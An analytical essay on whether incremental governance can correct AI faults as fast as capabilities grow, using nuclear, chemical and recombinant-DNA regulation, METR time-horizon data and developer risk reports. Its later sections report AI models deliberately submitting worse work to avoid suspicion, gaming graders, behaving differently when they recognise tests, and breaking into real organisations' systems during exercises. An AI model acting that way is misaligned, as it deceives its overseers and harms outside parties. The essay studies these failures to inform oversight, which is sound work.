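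One strategy is to protect against the worst outcome before anything goes wrong. The American government built most of its early nuclear reactors in the Idaho desert, where an accident would hurt few people. General Electric wanted to build one near its laboratory outside Schenectady, New York, and its scientists proposed enclosing it in a gas-tight steel sphere. Regulators accepted this, and containment became standard. But by 1966 utilities were ordering reactors about six times as powerful as any in operation, whose cores, if they melted, might break through the containment.

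From 1967 regulators therefore relied mainly on preventing accidents, and required backup systems to have their own backups. Nobody could list every way a reactor might fail, so the requirements kept growing. Building a reactor due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt, and officials expected one due in the early 1980s to take 8.5. The protections did limit the harm from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People living within fifty miles received, on average, less than 1 per cent of a year's natural background radiation.

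Regulators can also take precautions before they have proof of harm. In the 1970s the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons because of a theory that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet observed any damage. Manufacturers could still use the chemicals in refrigerators and solvents. The ban reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit the remaining uses.

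Setting priorities matters when there are too many possible dangers to study. Americans were using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals in the 1980s, so a government committee picked a few each year for further testing. Officials considered how much of each chemical was produced, whether it resembled known carcinogens and how many people were exposed to it. Even so, researchers had adequately tested only about 2,000 chemicals to see whether they could cause cancer.

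Learning from experience is still necessary, but people may get hurt first. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe ones. The agency quickly withdrew its approval and the plant stopped production, but officials did not act on the earlier evidence until workers became ill.

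The remaining strategy is to test for the danger deliberately, as biologists did with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared an epidemic, and he cancelled the experiment. In 1974 scientists voluntarily stopped the riskiest work. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six types of experiment and ranked the rest by hazard. The more hazardous of these permitted experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

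Researchers then tested whether these fears were justified. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the weakened bacteria, and the bacteria all died within days. Other scientists tried to create a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it did so much less often than the virus itself would have. Critics replied that this combination was still a new way to catch the disease. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by 1982 it no longer prohibited any type of experiment.

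Morone and Woodhouse consider this the nearest thing to a complete system. Regulators started with strict precautions, investigated, and adjusted the precautions to fit what they learned. Morone and Woodhouse admit it was also their easiest case, because scientists could contain the organisms and test the worst outcomes in a laboratory. Small AI models are similar in this respect, but larger ones may be more like reactors that have outgrown their containment. The computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025). At that rate, a sixfold increase takes little more than a year. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but developers who increase it this quickly need to keep checking whether their safeguards still work.

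### Revisable rules and if-then commitments

Kolt and colleagues want adaptive governance, in which officials keep revising the rules for AI as they learn more. Some existing frameworks allow for this. The American government describes its voluntary guide to managing AI risk as a living document, and the European Union can change parts of its AI Act without passing a new law. But none of the four frameworks they compare specifies what information should lead to a revision. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, since nobody can list every contingency. But it also lets officials ignore a warning without breaking any rule. And a rule that is easy to revise may also be easy to abolish, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025.

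Supporters of planning also argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as early results from testers trying to make a model misbehave. If the number of connected systems with a fault doubles every week, waiting six weeks for the final report means dealing with 64 times as many failures. Six weeks of extra safeguards would cost only about six times as much as one week. The argument is weaker for faults that don't spread between systems.

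*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes a bolder way round Collingridge's dilemma. Agencies would temporarily ban a risky new technology while they organised experiments to find out how to regulate it, so that they could write rules before the industry was powerful enough to block them. The article applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is easier for some AI products than for most technologies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. But when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. People had become attached to GPT-4o in little more than a year, and a business that had built its work around a model would find losing it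 even harder. A developer cannot roll back a model that people have already downloaded.

A developer that makes an if-then commitment decides how to respond to a warning before it arrives. If tests show that a model has a given dangerous capability, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place or stop until it does. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't get this help and that thieves couldn't steal the model.

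People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon get a safeguard, while those who doubt such models will ever exist expect the promise to restrict them little. Lindblom saw the same advantage in policies that people could support for different reasons. Unlike an ordinary muddler, a developer who makes such a commitment has to say beforehand what evidence would change its behaviour.

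### Viatopia

A society could also plan to stay able to change its mind about much larger questions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines "viatopia" as an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, good public debate and a wide range of futures that people could still choose.

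MacAskill rejects utopias because earlier generations' visions of a perfect society often look terrible now. But he thinks "we can't just muddle through", because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to set priorities. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He doubts that Popper's piecemeal engineering can settle that choice.

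It isn't clear that viatopia answers it either. MacAskill lists both abundance, which is a reason to go faster, and low catastrophic risk, which is a reason to go slower, without saying how to weigh them. He also wants to keep many futures possible while making the institutions that protect this freedom hard to overturn, which would be a problem if they turned out to be badly designed. Viatopia is more useful as a test of individual decisions, because people can ask whether a step would close off futures they might later want.

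AI might help keep those choices open by making agreements easier to reach. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much work to establish the facts, settle the terms and check compliance. Trustworthy AI assistants could do more of this work, and tamper-proof sensors could help verify the results. Large groups might then agree to pay for shared defences against cyberattacks or new pathogens, and each agreement would make the next one easier. This path has no fixed end state, but it depends on AI progress staying gradual. It would fail if one company, country or AI got far enough ahead to ignore everybody else, or if the assistants were misaligned.

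### Triggers, broken promises and rivals

Planned correction requires somebody to choose a trigger before anyone knows the right level. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that people near a reactor should face a risk of dying in a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in any accident. By Morone and Woodhouse's reckoning, a reactor should then have at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Experience could hardly ever confirm this. Suppose that 100 reactors ran for a century without such an accident, and that the true yearly risk for each was one in 20,000, which is fifty times too high. The chance of such a clean record would still be

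e^(−10,000/20,000) ≈ 61%.

Regulators can reply that they don't need to find the right level at once, because they can start with a strict trigger and relax it as evidence comes in, as the NIH did. Starting strict is safer because a trigger that is too loose may lead to permanent harm, while one that is too strict wastes time and money. But this works only if tests can eventually show that relaxing the trigger is safe. Biologists had such tests, but reactor engineers mostly didn't, so the engineers' precautions had no obvious stopping point.

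Companies and governments can also abandon a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. An if-then commitment is easy to make while the dangerous capability is far off, but by the time a model has that capability, the developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model and promised it to customers. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to the commitment as well as the technology. Some frontier developers have already rewritten their commitments.

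The best remedy is to give somebody else the power to enforce the commitment. The NIH paid for much of the early work on recombinant DNA, so scientists who wanted grants had a reason to follow its rules. Critics thought this arrangement also encouraged scientists to play down the risks. Frontier developers raise their own money, so a government would need another way to make them comply, such as a legal penalty or control over their supply of chips. It would have to set this up before the companies became too important to confront.

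Rivalry between developers is harder to deal with. Croy points out that in a race it may be reasonable to accept a less flexible design, and Collingridge himself named competition as an obstacle to control. Some safeguards barely slow development, such as keeping the previous model ready to restore. Competition can even lead engineers to invent better safeguards. Officials allowed the Schenectady reactor partly because they feared that the United States would lose its lead in atomic energy if the reactor were moved to Idaho, and the steel sphere let the scientists stay near their laboratory.

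Nobody can count on such an invention, though, and a developer that waits months for test results will always lose some of its lead. It could promise to wait on the condition that its rivals also wait. But if every developer makes that promise and none can check on the others, they can all continue at full speed without breaking it.

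## Whether correction can keep pace

While a developer waits for test results, models elsewhere keep improving. By the time regulators agree on a remedy, they may face systems much more capable than the one that caused the harm.

The size of the problem depends on a ratio. If capability doubles every T months and a correction takes D months, then before the correction takes effect capability grows by a factor of

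2^(D/T).

Let D be the time between a problem appearing and its remedy arriving, and T the time AI capability takes to double. By the time the remedy arrives, systems are twice as capable as those that prompted it if D equals T, and eight times as capable if D is three times T.

### From one month to sixty-four

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models about 64 months later, in August 2026. The usual source for T is METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. METR earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months. The plot that METR updated in November 2026 had shown it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

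| Correction | D in months | Growth if T = 7 | Growth if T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a fault within a month | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| A regulator takes a year | 12 | 3.3 | 8 |
| The AI Act, counted from ChatGPT's release | 44 | about 80 | about 2,000 |
| The AI Act, counted from the Commission's proposal | 64 | about 560 | about 65,000 |

The third row is arguably fairer to the EU than the fourth. The Commission's first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Act became law in August 2024, and the 24 months after that were a transition period that lawmakers chose.

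The figures for longer delays are very rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and finds that this moves the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A change of that size hardly matters for a one-month correction, but over 64 months, changing T from 4.4 to 3.6 months raises the factor from about 24,000 to about 225,000. On any of these estimates, the Act's drafters were still writing for a very different technology from the one the Commission can now regulate.

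### What doubles every four months

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people take to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

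The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. The people METR times are also new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

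Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double its general ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 65,000-fold increase therefore means that a model can do tasks 65,000 times as long, but nobody knows how much more dangerous that makes it.

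Progress on real work may also be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this pattern lasts, T for real research is longer than the tests suggest, but four months is a short record. If the gap instead stayed constant, T would not change and real work would trail the tests by about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings.

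### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Other evidence suggests that T is getting shorter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

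METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main published measure, an index combining scores from many benchmarks, showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure for all developers, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

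Doubling the pace halves the doubling time, T, which squares the growth factor over any fixed period. If growth in time horizons sped up as much as the index did, T would fall from four months to two, and time horizons would grow 64-fold instead of eightfold while a regulator took a year to respond.

Whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising depends on the cause. A new kind of model can raise it once and leave it at the new level, whereas AI that does AI research could keep raising it. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and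 credited reasoning models.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more research labour a doubled pace of progress implies. Suppose more computing power and better methods each supplied half of the old pace. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model, tripling their output takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report twelve times.

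Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace as the easy ideas run out. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't judge how well founded that conclusion is.

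Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Someone who saw only public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who watches only released products may therefore be planning around an outdated T.

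### What agents still fail to do

AI does not yet do most research alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without help, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that serves models to users.

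*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. They also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one technique, so it doesn't establish a general limit, but it shows that a company can get a large speed-up from AI long before AI can replace its researchers.

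METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The correction loop depends on someone designing tests that reveal faults. If agents speed up coding before they can design good tests, T will shorten sooner than D. OpenAI's figures are more encouraging, since an agent that monitors a training run well could help people catch some faults early.

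### Quick repairs and slow laws

An incrementalist can accept all of these figures and still expect correction to keep up, because harm does not necessarily grow with capability. If organisations adopt AI slowly, most people will encounter a new capability long after a laboratory first measures it. Some remedies also keep working as models improve. Anthropic, for example, took about six months to train its models not to blackmail. At T = 4, capability would have grown by a factor of about 2.8 in that time, yet the fix still worked in later, stronger models.

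Small steps can also be quick. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, and capability grows by less than 2 per cent in that time if it doubles every four months (T = 4). But the delay D starts when the harm starts, and a company that reacts within days of noticing a fault may have taken much longer to notice it. Noticing the fault in Epic's sepsis tool took four years, long enough at T = 4 for twelve doublings, or about a 4,000-fold increase in capability.

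Legislatures have a minimum D that engineers do not, because they have to draft a law, hear objections, assemble a majority and give people time to comply. They can move fast in an emergency. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But lawmakers saved that time mostly by debating less, so a legislature that tries to match a short T gives up some of the scrutiny that finds mistakes.

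Most of the delay comes from creating an authority rather than using one. The EU took 64 months to give the Commission its powers, but the next correction won't need another AI Act. The EU's planned investigations of developers and American export controls on models both rely on laws already in force. This is a good reason to create broad powers early, though doing so helps less with a danger that no existing power covers, because creating a new power would bring another long delay.

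The other way to reduce the ratio is to lengthen T. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki wants both voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down. If T rose from four months to eight, growth during a year-long correction would be by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8. Slowing down helps with every correction, including corrections of faults that nobody has found yet, whereas a faster repair helps with only one.

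### How to tell that correction is falling behind

A short T and a long D are a reason to worry, but they don't show that correction is failing. Better evidence of failure would be a rising number of serious faults that people find in one generation of models but don't fix before a more capable generation comes into use. The blackmail fault doesn't add to that number, because it was fixed in time.

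Anthropic's handling of its own warning threshold is less reassuring. Its policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

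METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In late September, Anthropic published an estimate for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That was nearly four months after the July models, or about one doubling at T = 4.

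Nobody was hurt in that time, and METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. The dispute was also partly about rounding. But a developer is supposed to respond faster than the rest of the system, and here it took months to acknowledge a warning it had defined itself and could measure with its own data. A month is therefore a reasonable estimate of D for an obvious fault that is easy to fix, but probably too short for an ambiguous one that might require a company to slow down.

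## Whether the feedback can be trusted

Anthropic could measure how fast its own research was going. Measuring whether a model would deceive its developers is much harder, and responding quickly doesn't help if the measurement is wrong.

### What developers can read

A language model works by multiplying huge arrays of numbers. Its developers can record every number, but they don't know what most of them mean. They can get some idea of what the model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can also study the numbers directly, which researchers call interpretability.

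Written reasoning has exposed faults that the answers alone would have hidden. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented for Claude Mythos. A model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who saw only the solution might have taken it for an honest effort. Outsiders can sometimes read such reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

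But models don't write down everything they act on. Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, studied two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. In 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, they wrote about what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, would reward. In 39 to 42 per cent, they took a final action aimed at the grader, so at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained such an action without any matching written reasoning.

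Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, a model may learn to write whatever scores well. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, and that it had happened quite a lot.

Interpretability can detect some of what the text leaves out. Anthropic monitored the internal states of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training score.

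Researchers can answer only narrow questions with these methods. A detector finds only the patterns they built it to find, and nobody knows how many episodes the Opus monitor missed. A model can also be aware of a grader and still behave well. In 2026 researchers could detect some ideas inside a model, but they couldn't list all the aims that guided it.

### Behaving well for the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Developers can't easily spot this. As long as the grader rewards what they intend, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one do the same things. The team therefore changed what the models believed:

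1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.
2. They used an AI to turn each description into thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts.
3. They trained one copy of the same model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

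They repeated this with an earlier and a later version of o3, and ran about 300 trials for each figure below.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it thought would earn a reward. A tester who saw only the third column would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest.

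The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They also found that training a model to cheat on tests made it much more reward-seeking in general. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

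The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that customers used would behave. Højmark and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment on released models.

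### Recognising a test

A model that tries to please graders has more opportunity to mislead people if it can also tell when they are testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues studied this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92.

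*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The researchers trained o3 to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that part of the reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it thought it was in a test and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, though nobody knows how much.

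This uncertainty has already affected how people interpret a real incident. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers can build on the improvement if it came from training, but the fault may still be there if the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

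A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In four other incidents, evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, as a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued despite evidence that the systems were real. Engineers who accepted the company's first explanation would have fixed the connection and left the models unchanged.

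### What a passed test is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much test recognition matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches a share c of unsafe models, the chance that a model is unsafe after passing is

0.1 × (1 − c) / [0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9].

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, passing a test that catches 80 per cent of unsafe models lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If unsafe models recognise the test and it catches only 10 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance to only about 9 per cent. If the developer thinks these two cases equally likely, the average catch rate is 45 per cent and a pass lowers the chance to about 6 per cent, a much smaller reduction than the test's designers intended.

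A failure is much more informative than a pass. In this example, a model that fails must be unsafe, whether the test catches 80 per cent of unsafe models or 10 per cent. Tests that models can recognise are therefore still useful for finding faults to repair, but a pass is poor evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Muddling through requires both finding faults and judging safety, because at each step somebody has to decide whether to continue.

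### METR's agreement and its doubts

Anthropic had to make such a judgement about its own models in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk report for February to July, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout the company's models is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. It gives four grounds, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", including experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the results of alignment tests. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. These may not be, because what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes partly from tests that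 those models may have recognised. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

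Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers had raised a similar doubt in March, when METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests.

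METR's agreement reassures incrementalists only temporarily, because limited capability is the one reason for low risk that developers are working to remove. METR also has trouble confirming that a model's capability is limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. Those are good reasons to believe this model was limited, but they wouldn't apply to a successor without those weaknesses.

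More access doesn't remove every doubt. METR saw far more internal evidence for its November study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but it reported that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Staff at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

### Harms that take years to show

Some harms are hard to see even though nobody is hiding them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 paper by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, measured one of these at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when doctors still did some examinations without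 the AI, the rate in those examinations was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

Relying on the AI may have made the doctors less skilled or attentive, but the comparison was observational, so heavier workloads or different patients could explain part of the fall. Individual doctors had little chance of noticing it. The 19 doctors averaged about 34 of the later examinations each, and in a sample that small, chance alone typically moves the detection rate by seven or eight points, which is more than the six-point fall.

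Any extra cancers would appear much later still, in the 2030s, because an adenoma usually takes about a decade or more to become cancer, and most never do. By then, they would be mixed with the effects of changes in diet, screening and treatment. Researchers found an early sign because adenoma detection is a good intermediate measure and the centres still did some examinations without AI. If doctors had used AI for every patient, their unaided skill could have declined without anyone measuring it until the AI failed.

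Effects on jobs and politics are rarely so easy to measure. An employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and interest rates or a weak economy may explain that decision as well as AI does. Trust in elections can fall for many reasons at once. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors rather than a single event. Barak offers this as a judgement and doesn't try to measure it.

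He also doubts that slowing AI down would automatically give society useful time to adapt, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. This qualifies the case for lengthening capability's doubling time. Extra time helps engineers with a fault they are already looking for, but it may do little about a diffuse harm unless somebody uses it to collect the right data, for example by keeping a comparison group that works without AI.

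### Faults that people did catch

Incrementalists can point out that somebody caught most of the faults described here. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI measured reward-seeking and published the results, and a government institute reported the unauthorised actions of Mythos 5. An outside check also helped Anthropic find one of its four break-ins. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found some that the search had missed, including transcripts of a fourth incident, which dated from January.

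Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company next searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search, because one with only a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

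The record is better evidence that people eventually catch faults than that they catch them quickly. The January incident went unnoticed for seven months. According to the blogger's account of the August risk report, Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. This happened without any model needing to deceive anyone. If capability doubles every four months, it grows nearly sevenfold in eleven months.

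Barak has a more general reason for optimism. He thinks current misalignment is "bounded", meaning that a model's failures stay related to the task it was given. It might take a forbidden shortcut, but it doesn't pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated plan. If so, an AI monitor won't conspire with the model it is watching, and developers can improve detection by adding more monitors. Barak admits that tests for scheming will get harder as models grow more capable, so he wants developers to monitor models throughout training and catch scheming before a model is good at hiding it. He also favours wide release, because millions of users may notice failures that would go unnoticed inside a company or government.

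The o3 results are compatible with this view, since a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task is still doing what it was assigned. But Barak acknowledges that scheming could emerge as models become more capable, and his argument for adding monitors would fail if it did.

Outsiders can help most by producing evidence of their own. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to test hypotheses about risk and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. She is partly arguing for the role of her employer, METR, though her proposal would also expose METR's mistakes.

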